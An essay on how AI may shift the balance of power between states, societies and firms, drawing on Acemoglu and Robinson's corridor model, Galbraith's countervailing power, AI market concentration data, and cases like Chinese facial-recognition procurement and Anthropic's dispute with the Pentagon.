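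AI could also change democratic feedback. Researchers have begun to build "digital twins", models that predict what a particular citizen thinks about policy and might one day vote on her behalf. Officials would hear from far more people, but a manipulated or inaccurate twin would mislead them, and citizens might stop taking part themselves. In the corridor's terms, a society could lose its capacity to act together even if twins expressed its opinions very precisely.

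AI could also weaken the state relative to society. Bullock and colleagues foresee an arms race over what the state can see, in which AI agents could build financial structures too intricate for officials to follow or generate more activity than anyone can inspect. Bitcoin is a small precedent, since people have used it to launder money even though its ledger records every transaction.

In the future that Bullock and colleagues describe, criminals or companies may escape the state's control while most people are no better organised than before. Such a country would look more like a paper Leviathan than like the weak state in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where society dominates.

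Bullock and colleagues offer mechanisms and analogies but do not estimate which danger is more likely. When they examined the US government's inventory of over 1,000 uses of AI, they found no agents completing varied and complex tasks alone. The Defense Logistics Agency now runs agents autonomously, which makes the first step towards the despotic side easier to picture, though it is unclear how much judgement those agents exercise.

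Bullock and colleagues propose safeguards that include privacy technology, human oversight of automated offices and large-scale online deliberation. They cite Community Notes, the system on X through which users attach corrections to posts. A note appears if enough users find it valuable, and the published algorithm gives more weight to agreement among users with different politics. Most of the other safeguards require a government to limit itself, which a state that is gaining power relative to its society has little reason to do. Citizens can adopt privacy tools without permission, but Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that these tools also hinder legitimate policing.

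### Acemoglu's own worry

Acemoglu's public statements about AI have mostly concerned work. In a 2025 talk at MIT, reported by IWB Blog, he said that economics creates "a small or moderate bias towards too much automation". Managers under pressure to cut costs prefer tools that replace workers to tools that help workers do new things, because the savings from replacing workers are quick and fairly predictable. In his August 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, he argues that liberal democracy was popular because it delivered shared prosperity, good public services and a real voice in public affairs. AI that mainly replaces workers would weaken that bargain further.

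In an interview that month with Lichtenberg (2026), published as *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, Acemoglu said he did not think a liberal democracy could survive if 50%, 60% or 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable. He wants AI that makes workers more valuable, a reconsideration of how governments tax capital gains and wages, limits on the dominance of big technology companies and a stronger voice for workers.

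Acemoglu does not expect this soon. According to one reader's notes on a December 2025 interview with *Foreign Affairs*, *A Conversation With Daron Acemoglu* (2026), he put AI's contribution to American growth at about 1% over the coming decade. In an earlier essay, *Harms of AI*, he wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs he feared were imminent or substantial. By August 2026 he was more impressed by the technology. He told Lichtenberg that people who still dismissed the models as parrots had their heads in the sand, but also that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding.

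His threshold of 50% to 70% is a judgement, not a model result. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933 and American democracy survived, while German democracy collapsed that year after a similar slump. These cases fit the idea that the same shock can have opposite effects, but they also make any single danger level doubtful. In Acemoglu's own model, mass joblessness would mainly weaken society, and the well-organised country could not withstand a loss of 0.3 in society's strength.

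### Should the model have more players?

AI makes the model's omission of firms more serious. Suppose, in the thought experiment, that a large AI company has a capacity of 0.3 that it can lend to either side, and that capacities add up. In the poorly organised country, if the company lends its capacity to the state, society has 0.3 against the state's 0.9, and the result is despotism. If the company lends it to society, both sides have 0.6, and the result is the inclusive state. The company's choice of ally decides the outcome, but the two-player model doesn't cover how a company chooses.

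Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose four actors: people, the state, enterprises and AI itself. They treat a system as an actor if others respond to its outputs as decisions, have to arrange their behaviour around it and cannot easily bypass it. An automated system that freezes bank accounts could qualify. They compare this to the way courts and governments learned to treat corporations as actors, and do not claim that such a system is conscious or deserves legal rights.

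Each of the four actors can hold economic, physical and authoritative power, as well as power over what people know and how they interpret it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet list how each actor can restrain the others: people can refuse to use AI, governments can ban it, and companies can limit its capabilities. They also call for continuous monitoring of these relationships, with agreed signals for when to intervene, and for emergency uses of AI to expire automatically. They limit the argument to liberal democracies with market economies.

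Separating enterprises from both state and people is an improvement, but making AI a fourth actor is less convincing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list price manipulation, job displacement and misinformation among the ways AI checks the other actors. These are harms, and a system that manipulates prices for its owner does not restrain anyone who holds power. In such cases the company holds the power, and naming the AI as the actor obscures the company's role.

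Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that AI has no legitimacy of its own, because it borrows authority from whoever delegates decisions to it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and ministers abandoned it after a public outcry. The argument about borrowed authority suggests that the important contest was between the students and the ministers who had chosen the algorithm. It would make more sense to treat an AI system as a separate actor if nobody could switch it off or overrule it.

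The four-actor scheme also leaves little room for civil society. It assigns bodies such as universities and charities to one of the main actors according to who funds them and whom they answer to, so a state-funded laboratory may count as part of the state. Yet public broadcasters and universities sometimes embarrass the governments that fund them, and counting them as part of the state would hide this check on its power.

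### What if the state no longer needs society?

A more fundamental objection is that the basic model misrepresents the state's incentives. It assumes the country's output is fixed, so the elite lose nothing when society collapses and gain nothing from a technology that makes citizens' contribution unnecessary. The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that the elite would gain from AI for exactly that reason.

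Acemoglu and Robinson also examined versions in which a well-organised society makes the country more productive, and one of these can express the objection. Let φ be the amount that output f rises for each unit of societal capacity. The elite's expected winnings are H(s − x) × f, the chance that they win the fight multiplied by the prize. If society becomes slightly stronger, the prize grows but the elite become less likely to win it. The elite benefit overall only if:

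φ × H(s − x) > h(s − x) × f

In the despotic outcome of the numerical example, H is 0.92 and h is 0.39. With output at about 1, a ruler would want a slightly stronger society only if φ were above about 0.42. φ might be that high for a ruler who depends on skilled and cooperative citizens. As AI takes over their work, φ falls towards zero, and the ruler no longer has an economic reason to want citizens to be organised.

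In the model, a ruler can do little to weaken society, because each side chooses only its own investment. Real rulers can ban unions and arrest organisers, as Frederick William's officials did in Prussia. Adding such repression to the model would make despotism more likely than the basic version implies, and AI would make repression more attractive.

Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that its basic version already sets φ to zero, and the inclusive state is still stable. Citizens in that state are safe because they might win a fight, whether or not anyone finds them useful. On this view, AI could make everyone's labour unnecessary without ending liberty, provided people could still resist.

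The reply works only if people's ability to resist does not depend on their labor being needed, and much of it does. A strike has no force if the employer can run the factory without the strikers. Bullock and colleagues cite research arguing that manufacturing jobs made mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress, which strengthened ordinary people against autocrats. If that is right, automation would directly reduce society's capacity to resist. Votes, lawsuits and street protests depend less on anyone's job, but nobody has estimated how much of that capacity they could preserve on their own.

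Oil states offer a partial comparison, since a government funded by oil depends little on its citizens' work. Norway had strong unions and a long-established parliament when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it has stayed democratic. The Gulf monarchies had no comparable organisations when their oil money arrived, and their rulers have kept most of the power. Norway shows that a well-organised society can stay democratic when its state grows rich from oil. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs their labour, so it doesn't show that such a society would stay democratic if the state no longer needed its people's work.

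## Can customers, suppliers and workers hold the dominant AI firms in check?

A model with only a state and a society leaves out markets, where customers, suppliers and workers can resist a large firm. Galbraith described this resistance in his theory of countervailing power, which he published in *American Capitalism* (1952). At the time, a handful of firms dominated steel, cars and many other American industries.

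### Galbraith's answer to big business

Economists had long expected competition among sellers to keep prices down. Galbraith thought this had largely stopped working, because a few big sellers can avoid a price war without meeting to agree on it. Yet the American economy was doing well, which would be odd if competition were the only restraint on private power. He concluded that the restraint now came from strong buyers on the other side of the market.

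Galbraith's clearest example was steel. In the early 1920s, steelworkers still worked twelve hours a day and 72 hours a week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed over. A worker who refused these hours had few other employers to turn to. Galbraith argued that the companies' power eventually led to the United Steelworkers, because it gave workers a reason to organise and profits they could seek a share of.

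He explained chain stores in the same way. Manufacturers were making large profits, and a big enough customer could claim a share. Sears bought tyres at 29 to 40% below the market price. Farmers formed co-operatives, with mixed results. A co-operative that sold its members' milk or livestock could not stop them from producing more or selling on their own, so it could seldom hold goods back until the price improved. One that bought fertiliser or petrol did better, because it could limit the savings to its members.

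Galbraith called countervailing power "self-generating", since a monopoly creates both the need for an opponent and the reward for becoming one. The Marxist critic Vance pointed out in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (1954) that strong unions also existed in coal mining and clothing, where employers were weak. Galbraith had admitted these exceptions, and he did not expect opposition to form everywhere without help. In a passage that appears in Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover*, he predicted that liberals would come to stand for strengthening weak bargaining positions, and conservatives for defending those who already had power.

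Galbraith also described how countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply. A seller can then turn away even a very large customer that asks for a discount. Unions and employers also have little reason to fight, since they can agree on higher wages and pass the cost on in higher prices. Galbraith thought a buyer's best hope might then be to join forces with the seller and share the proceeds.

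Economists attacked the theory at the American Economic Association's meeting in December 1953. George Stigler, who later won the Nobel prize, called it "a dogma, not a theory" and asked why powerful buyers would eliminate a monopolist's excess profit when they could take a share of it. Galbraith conceded that shops probably passed their savings on because retailing was still competitive, which meant that ordinary competition was partly responsible for the lower prices. He also said that lower prices were the wrong test. Unions and farm organisations had eased dangerous social tensions, and he thought peace in the coalfields was worth more expensive coal.

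### A supplier, a shop and a price

Stigler's objection is easier to see with numbers. Suppose one supplier makes a product for 20 a unit, one shop sells it, and neither has other costs. At a price of P, customers buy Q = 100 − P units.

If the supplier sets a wholesale price w, the shop earns (100 − Q − w) × Q and does best by ordering Q = (100 − w)/2 units. Knowing this, the supplier chooses w to maximise (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which gives w = 60. The shop orders 20 units and charges 80. The price is so high because each firm adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

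If the shop is strong enough to insist on paying 40, it orders 30 units and charges 70. The shop and its customers both gain at the supplier's expense, which is the result Galbraith had in mind.

Two firms that bargain over everything can do better still. They can agree on the quantity that maximizes their combined profit, (P − 20) × (100 − P), which means selling 40 units at a price of 60 and making 1,600 between them. Bargaining power then affects only how they divide the 1,600, and the customer pays 60 either way.

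The division depends on outside options. Suppose the firms split equally whatever they gain from a deal. If neither has an alternative, each gets 800. If the shop could buy an equally good product elsewhere for 40, it could earn 900 without this supplier, and a deal would add 700. The shop would then get 900 + 350 = 1,250 and the supplier 350, even though the shop never buys the other product.

| Arrangement | Shop's price | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Shop's profit |
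|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier names a price of 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Strong shop pays 40 | 70 | 30 | 600 | 900 |
| Full bargain, no alternatives | 60 | 40 | 800 | 800 |
| Full bargain, shop could buy elsewhere at 40 | 60 | 40 | 350 | 1,250 |

If many identical shops competed, each would have to sell at roughly what it paid, so an item bought wholesale for 40 would sell for about 40. But shops in such a competitive market are rarely big enough to win the discount.

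### When do customers gain?

Later models mostly confirm that customers benefit from a strong buyer only if that buyer still has rivals. In *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, Dobson and Waterson (1997) model retailers that negotiate with a monopoly supplier. With fewer retailers, shelf prices fall only if customers see the shops as very close substitutes. Even then, the supplier might protect its profits by refusing to supply some shops.

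*Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen, 2003) gives Galbraith more support. In its model, the discounts a dominant retailer gets from suppliers can reach its customers, but only if the retailer has small competitors. Gaudin (2017) found that larger buyers often negotiate lower prices, but their customers generally don't benefit, because the growth that strengthens a retailer's position with suppliers also gives it more power over shoppers.

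*Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008) surveys why large buyers get discounts. They may cost less per unit to serve, and they can threaten to make the product themselves. A very large order also tempts suppliers to undercut one another. Studies of American drug wholesaling and hospital services found discounts for size only where suppliers competed, which suggests that a large customer may gain little from its size when it faces a monopolist.

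Some of the best evidence comes from American hospitals, which bargain with health insurers over prices. *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition* (Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town, 2022) estimates that a typical hospital merger would raise hospital prices by 4.3% where insurers were relatively fragmented, but by only 0.97% where a few insurers dominated. Patients may not benefit from the lower prices. *Countervailing Power*, Alexander's 2020 review for the American Antitrust Institute, cites studies in which insurers paid hospitals less but premiums still rose. Alexander argues that two monopolists who trade with each other will soon find it more profitable to overcharge everyone else than to fight.

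Alexander accepts that unions and farm co-operatives are different. American law exempts both from parts of antitrust because legislators cared more about workers' and farmers' living standards than about competition in those markets. This reasoning, which is close to the defence Galbraith fell back on in 1953, judges countervailing power by whom it protects. A large bank that bargains hard with an AI company may protect only itself.

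### Companies that buy AI models

Businesses that build AI models into their products are this market's closest equivalent to Galbraith's chain stores, and they have a growing choice of sellers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers on the price–performance frontier, which consists of the best models available at each price, rose from 2 to 8 over three years, and a developer usually stays there for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

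The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic. Concentration is often measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal firms to five. That is still above 1,800, the level above which American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated.

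Du found that the price per token (a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes) of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years. The price of flagship models showed almost no steady trend, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. A company that can manage with a decent model therefore has far more bargaining power than one that needs the strongest. The OECD notes that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, and that agents use so many tokens per task that a company's total bill can rise while the price per token falls.

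Few customers switch AI providers, but many seem to want the option. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, but the share of large companies using models from three or more developers rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built an internal system that lets its more than 200,000 employees switch between outside models, and its head of data said the bank did not want to be "beholden to any one model provider". Goldman Sachs did something similar.

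Not all customers have diversified this much. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses used models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models. The leading models changed often, but most firms sent most of their work to a single model, and the firms that used several seemed to be experimenting. A firm with several contracts can still depend on one supplier, because the other contracts strengthen its bargaining position only to the extent that its engineers can move the work quickly.

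### Open-weight models as an outside option

A customer who dislikes an AI company's terms can also turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same ability. A firm that downloads a model keeps its copy, so the developer cannot later raise the price, alter the model or cut off the service. Customers of closed models lack this protection. When OpenAI changed how developers could access its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

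Most customers still pay for closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Brookings puts the closed models' share of revenue at 96%.

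Open models may restrain the sellers of closed models even if few customers switch to them. The shop in the example took most of the profit because it could have bought a substitute, though it never did. A better test than how many customers switch is whether sellers of closed models cut their prices when a good open model appears. Du found that price cuts sped up around May 2024 and attributes this to competition. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open-weight model and started a price war in China. One episode is weak evidence, and the eightfold price gap that remained in 2025 suggests that customers of closed models still had reasons to stay.

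Some of those reasons are technical. A company that switches has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test the results and reconnect its other software. The OECD expects these switching costs to rise as agents become more deeply integrated into firms' computer systems, especially if nervous customers buy models and security software as a bundle. But companies do switch if the savings are big enough. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

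Open-weight models also depend on developers continuing to release them. Several of the strongest, including DeepSeek's, come from Chinese companies, so either the Chinese or the US government could restrict them. If new releases were banned, customers could still use models they had already downloaded, but these would be out of date within months.

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, doubt that these models are as open as their makers claim. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source but withheld the data and code used to train it. Those omissions matter a lot to a researcher who wants to study the model or a rival who wants to rebuild it, but a business that only wants to run it can still leave its old supplier. Stucke and Ezrachi also used data from 2023, when open models were clearly worse than the best closed ones. That gap has since narrowed.

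### Chips and computing power

Open-weight models give customers an alternative to the companies that develop models, but not to the companies that supply the chips. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI. The OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market that year.

In 2024 demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, and AI developers waited months for time on cloud servers, according to Stucke and Ezrachi. Galbraith expected countervailing power to disappear in such conditions. Nvidia's customers included some of the richest companies in the world, but a seller that can't meet demand has no need to offer any of them better terms. Smaller developers cannot threaten to make their own chips, but the biggest buyers can, as one would expect from Snyder's survey. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all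 design their own AI chips.

Cloud companies, in turn, have power over the AI developers that rent their computers. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in technology, wrote in 2025 that Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing in return for 20% of its revenue, access to its technology and a commitment to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could also block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. In an October 2025 settlement, Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and took a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing business first.

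Microsoft was a check on OpenAI in the ordinary sense, because it could refuse something OpenAI badly wanted. It consented in exchange for shares and sales. In the example, this corresponds to the two firms dividing the 1,600, and nothing in the deal's public terms gave any of it to customers or citizens.

Investments tie these companies together even more closely. Microsoft had reportedly invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, and by 2024 Google and Amazon had put over $2 billion and $4 billion respectively into Anthropic. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that was supposed to offer an alternative to the giants, but CoreWeave's filings showed that it depended heavily on Microsoft as a customer. A supplier that owns a stake in its customer gains when the customer does well, so it has less reason to hold the customer back. Galbraith's remark about buyers and sellers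 joining forces in a shortage describes this fairly well.

AI Now argues that the large cloud companies gain both when computing power is scarce, because they control the supply, and when models become more efficient, because their costs fall and people use AI more. In January 2025 DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power made Nvidia's shares fall almost 17% in a day, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

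### Should competition authorities step in?

Stucke and Ezrachi want governments to act before these positions become entrenched, because they argue that it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it. They call one danger the Venus flytrap, after the plant that lures and traps insects. Google attracted phone makers and app developers to its Android system by keeping it open. Once Android ran on about three-quarters of the world's mobile devices, Google imposed fees and made phone makers install its search engine. Stucke and Ezrachi fear that developers who build on one AI model will give it data that improves it, which will attract more developers and make leaving harder. Competition officials have told them that regulators missed this pattern in search and social media.

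In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the legal scholar Barnett (2026) compares this approach to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that the partnerships are an efficient division of labour, with the large platforms supplying money and computers and the AI developers supplying expertise. Most developers work with several platforms, so no platform can easily shut rivals out. He also notes that leaders in digital markets can fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone arrived.

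The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, takes a similar view in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*. It argues that AI differs from social media because a person gains little when other people use the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly even though older technology companies had far more data.

Some participants in this debate have an interest in its outcome. ICLE has received money from Google, among other companies. AI Now relies mainly on grants from charitable foundations, although its founders worked at Microsoft and Google when they set it up. Stucke co-founded a law firm that handles competition cases. Barnett's opening note mentions no funder. These ties don't settle who is right, but a company under investigation helps to pay for some of the arguments against investigating it.

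Events since 2024 support Barnett and ICLE on models, where newcomers keep arriving and leaders keep changing, but they support Stucke and Ezrachi on the infrastructure those models run on. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, which hardly anyone else could match. Barnett's evidence that AI developers deal with several platforms at once is good reason to think Anthropic can play Amazon off against Google, but it doesn't show that a new developer could manage without any of the largest technology companies.

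Competition authorities have intervened most where a firm with an existing monopoly enters the AI market. Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025 after Meta built its AI assistant into WhatsApp without letting users remove it. Meta then changed its business terms to bar companies whose main product was an AI assistant from using WhatsApp's business service. Italy imposed interim measures, and the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority opened their own inquiries. The ban matters most for small assistants such as Luzia, because they have few other ways to reach users, whereas ChatGPT has its own app and website. In September 2025, the judge in the US Google search case banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine.

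These cases are narrow, and some powerful companies may fall outside them. The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates companies that control listed services such as search engines and app stores. ICLE points out that a stand-alone AI application may not fit any category on the list, however large it grows. An authority could then order Google to give rival assistants access to Android but could not impose a similar duty on a company whose only product is a chatbot. ICLE sees this as a reason to rethink rules that focus on the older technology giants, and warns against simply extending them.

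### Authors and publishers

Authors supply AI companies with an essential material, usually without their consent. The largest payment they have won so far came from Anthropic, which three authors had sued for copying books from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He then allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of the copyright owners of hundreds of thousands of books.

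American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, so Anthropic could in theory have owed tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. Anthropic had raised $13 billion days before it announced the deal.

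The authors' leverage came from the class action and the law on damages. Without them, each author would have faced Anthropic alone over a claim too small to cover the legal fees. They could not have won by withholding their books, because the settlement covers only past copying, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic can buy a second-hand copy, scan it and train on it. Authors have the same weakness as the farmers' selling co-operatives Galbraith described, which could not keep their product off the market. Other judges may rule differently on fair use, which would change authors' bargaining position more than negotiating skill could.

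Barnett, who sees little case for antitrust action, thinks this is where the market fails. He wants courts or legislators to strengthen copyright so that creators can sell licences, and notes that large content owners have already signed deals with AI developers. Stronger rights would probably help a newspaper group more than a novelist, because the newspaper has new material every day that an AI company may want, and it can sue if talks fail. Even the newspaper has trouble refusing Google, because blocking Google's search crawler also removes it from search results.

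### Workers on both sides of the technology

Most unions that bargain over AI negotiate with employers who use it. Film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as source material that would reduce a writer's credit and pay. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts kept a ban on fully automated terminals in their early 2025 contract, after a three-day strike.

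The writers and dockworkers won because employers could not yet do without them. The arithmetic of the shop and its supplier also applies to workers. Suppose a company and its staff make 1,600 together, and neither can make anything alone. If they split the gains from working together equally, the staff get 800. If AI lets the company make 900 without them, the staff's share falls to 350, half of the remaining 700, even if the company replaces no one. A cheap open-weight model improves a company's outside option when it bargains with an AI developer, but also when it bargains with its workers. Policies that spread AI widely would therefore strengthen customers' check on AI developers and weaken workers' check on their employers.

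Unions have reason to bargain early, while a strike would still hurt employers. A contract can turn temporary leverage into rules that last until the contract expires. The writers' guild could do this because it represents nearly all the writers the big American studios use. Most private-sector employees in the United States have no union to sign such a contract for them.

Engineers at the AI companies have better alternatives to their current jobs than any other workers in this market. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit organisation, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The employees had overruled the people in charge, but the board existed to restrain the company.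 They also held shares in OpenAI that were about to become much easier to sell, which gave them a reason to want business to carry on as before.

AI companies don't compete as hard for the people who label data and screen disturbing material for their systems. These people often work for contractors, frequently in poorer countries, so an AI company can replace a whole workforce by changing contractors. In 2023 more than 150 such workers, who had worked on systems for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, voted in Nairobi to form a union. They had a strong reason to organise, as Galbraith's theory predicts, but little bargaining power, because a contractor could hire replacements in another country.

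### People with no one to bargain for them

Galbraith thought Americans had never needed large consumer co-operatives like those in Britain and Scandinavia, because chain stores already bargained with manufacturers for them. Few intermediaries bargain with AI companies for chatbot users. Users can leave, and someone who asks a few questions a week can switch chatbots in minutes. But someone whose assistant has learned her writing style, her preferences and two years of her work would lose all of that by switching. Stucke and Ezrachi expect this kind of customisation to lock users in. Leaving also doesn't show the company what the user objected to.

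Small software firms that build on one company's model are more exposed. They accept the posted price, and the model's owner may launch a competing product. The larger of these firms can prepare to switch by regularly testing a second model, but a firm with three engineers may not have the time.

Some people affected by AI cannot switch to another provider because they never chose the product. If an employer uses AI to reject job applications, the employer is the customer and can compare models, demand a discount and threaten to leave. The rejected applicant has no contract with the AI company and may not know which one it is. Competition between AI companies therefore gives them little reason to treat her well, and may even encourage them to offer employers whatever is cheapest. To challenge the decision, she needs a law, a court willing to hear her, or an organisation that will take up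 cases like hers.

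## What is lost when governments and AI firms stop being separate?

The law protects a job applicant from unfair rejection by an AI system only if her government will enforce it against the companies involved. Enforcement is harder for a government that depends on those companies. The US government polices AI firms, but it also buys their models, negotiates voluntary safety agreements with them and owns part of a large chipmaker.

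### Why keep economic and political power apart?

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that private business protects political freedom because it gives people a living that the government does not control. One of his examples was the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the big studios refused to hire writers they suspected of communism, but some of these writers kept selling scripts under false names, and one won an Oscar as "Robert Rich". If the government had owned every studio, the writers would have had nobody to sell to.

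Friedman also thought economic power was easier to spread out than political power, because a new millionaire does not make the existing ones poorer, but a country has only one national government. A dissenter in a market economy needs to persuade only a few rich people to pay for his magazine, while a dissenter under socialism has to seek funding from the officials he wants to criticise. If the same people hold both kinds of power, Friedman warned, "concentration seems almost inevitable".

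The Hollywood blacklist is an awkward example for Friedman, because the studios drew it up themselves after a congressional committee searched for communists in the film industry. Private ownership let some blacklisted writers find work, but it did not stop firms from helping politicians punish them. Friedman accepted that capitalism alone did not guarantee political freedom, since fascist Italy and Spain both had private businesses.

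The political theorist Michael Walzer wanted separation to restrain business as well as government. "Liberalism is a world of walls, and each one creates a new liberty," he wrote in *Liberalism and the Art of Separation* (1984). The wall between church and state created freedom of religion. But Walzer thought liberals had neglected how wealth gets over the walls. His *Spheres of Justice* (1983) describes Pullman, Illinois, a town that the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. His company employed the residents, owned their homes and ran the town, so a worker who fell out with a manager could lose his house as well as his job. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the town.

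In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast argue that such separation is rare because most rulers have kept the peace by giving monopolies and other privileges to the people most able to start a war. Those people would lose their privileges if fighting broke out. A few societies instead let almost anyone found a company or a political party. North, Wallis and Weingast counted about 25 such countries, with 15% of the world's population.

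The "double balance" is the tendency of a country's political and economic systems to match each other. If a ruler decides who may open a bank, his opponents will struggle to finance a party, whereas if anyone may open one, bankers outside the ruling circle will have the money to demand a say in politics. This implies that a government that chose which AI firms could prosper would, in time, also influence who could compete for office.

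Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, worries most about firms. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. He wants a balance between the state and firms, because a weak state cannot resist large firms and a very strong one can extort money from them or hand out favours. He noted that of the world's 100 largest governments and companies by revenue in 2015, 69 were companies. Revenue overstates the size of companies, though, because a supermarket, for example, passes most of its takings on to suppliers.

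### Who controls whom?

A government can capture a firm by threatening its owners. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the Russian oil company Yukos, gave money to opposition parties until police arrested him in 2003. The authorities then sent Yukos enormous tax bills, and its main oilfields ended up with the state company Rosneft. Most other Russian tycoons kept their businesses and stayed out of opposition politics.

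Firms can also capture governments. In 1911 the American banana importer Samuel Zemurray helped pay for a coup in Honduras, and the new government rewarded his company with land and tax concessions. Firms in rich democracies usually rely on quieter methods, such as campaign donations and jobs for former regulators.

In state–firm fusion, a government and large firms depend on each other so much that neither can check the other. A government that runs its tax office and army on one company's AI cannot let that company fail, and the company cannot risk offending the government if it earns most of its money there. Neither side needs to give the other orders, and both may like the arrangement. It harms outsiders, such as rival firms and voters who want the company regulated. One way to spot fusion is to find the last time either side refused the other something important and see what consequences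 followed.

### Facial recognition in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence so far that an AI industry and an authoritarian government can strengthen each other. It uses news reports to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and matches them with records of almost three million government purchases. In the quarter after an area had unrest, its local government bought significantly more facial-recognition AI, along with high-resolution cameras to use with it.

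It was harder to establish whether facial recognition reduced later unrest, because places that buy a lot of it differ in other ways from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which local officials cannot influence and which sometimes makes protests more likely. Weather of that kind led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in the technology than it did elsewhere. They acknowledge that this is an indirect estimate of the technology's effect.

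The firms benefited as well. Those that won a facial-recognition contract produced about 49% more software products over the next two years, with increases in both commercial and government software, and became more likely to export. Firms without contracts were not measurably harmed. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), a companion study by the same economists, found that contracts giving firms access to more surveillance data led to more commercial software, which suggests that the data was part of the benefit.

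The finding on unrest is the weakest, because Chinese censors influence what newspapers report. If areas that bought more cameras also censored more, reported unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. Police are also natural customers for facial recognition, so the results may not apply to a chatbot company with millions of private users. Still, these firms earned more when the government wanted more control, and neither side had to capture the other for this to happen. Friedman had hoped that private firms would offset political power.

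### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the U.S. government use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use prohibited both, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor shut it down.

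In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic also held that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

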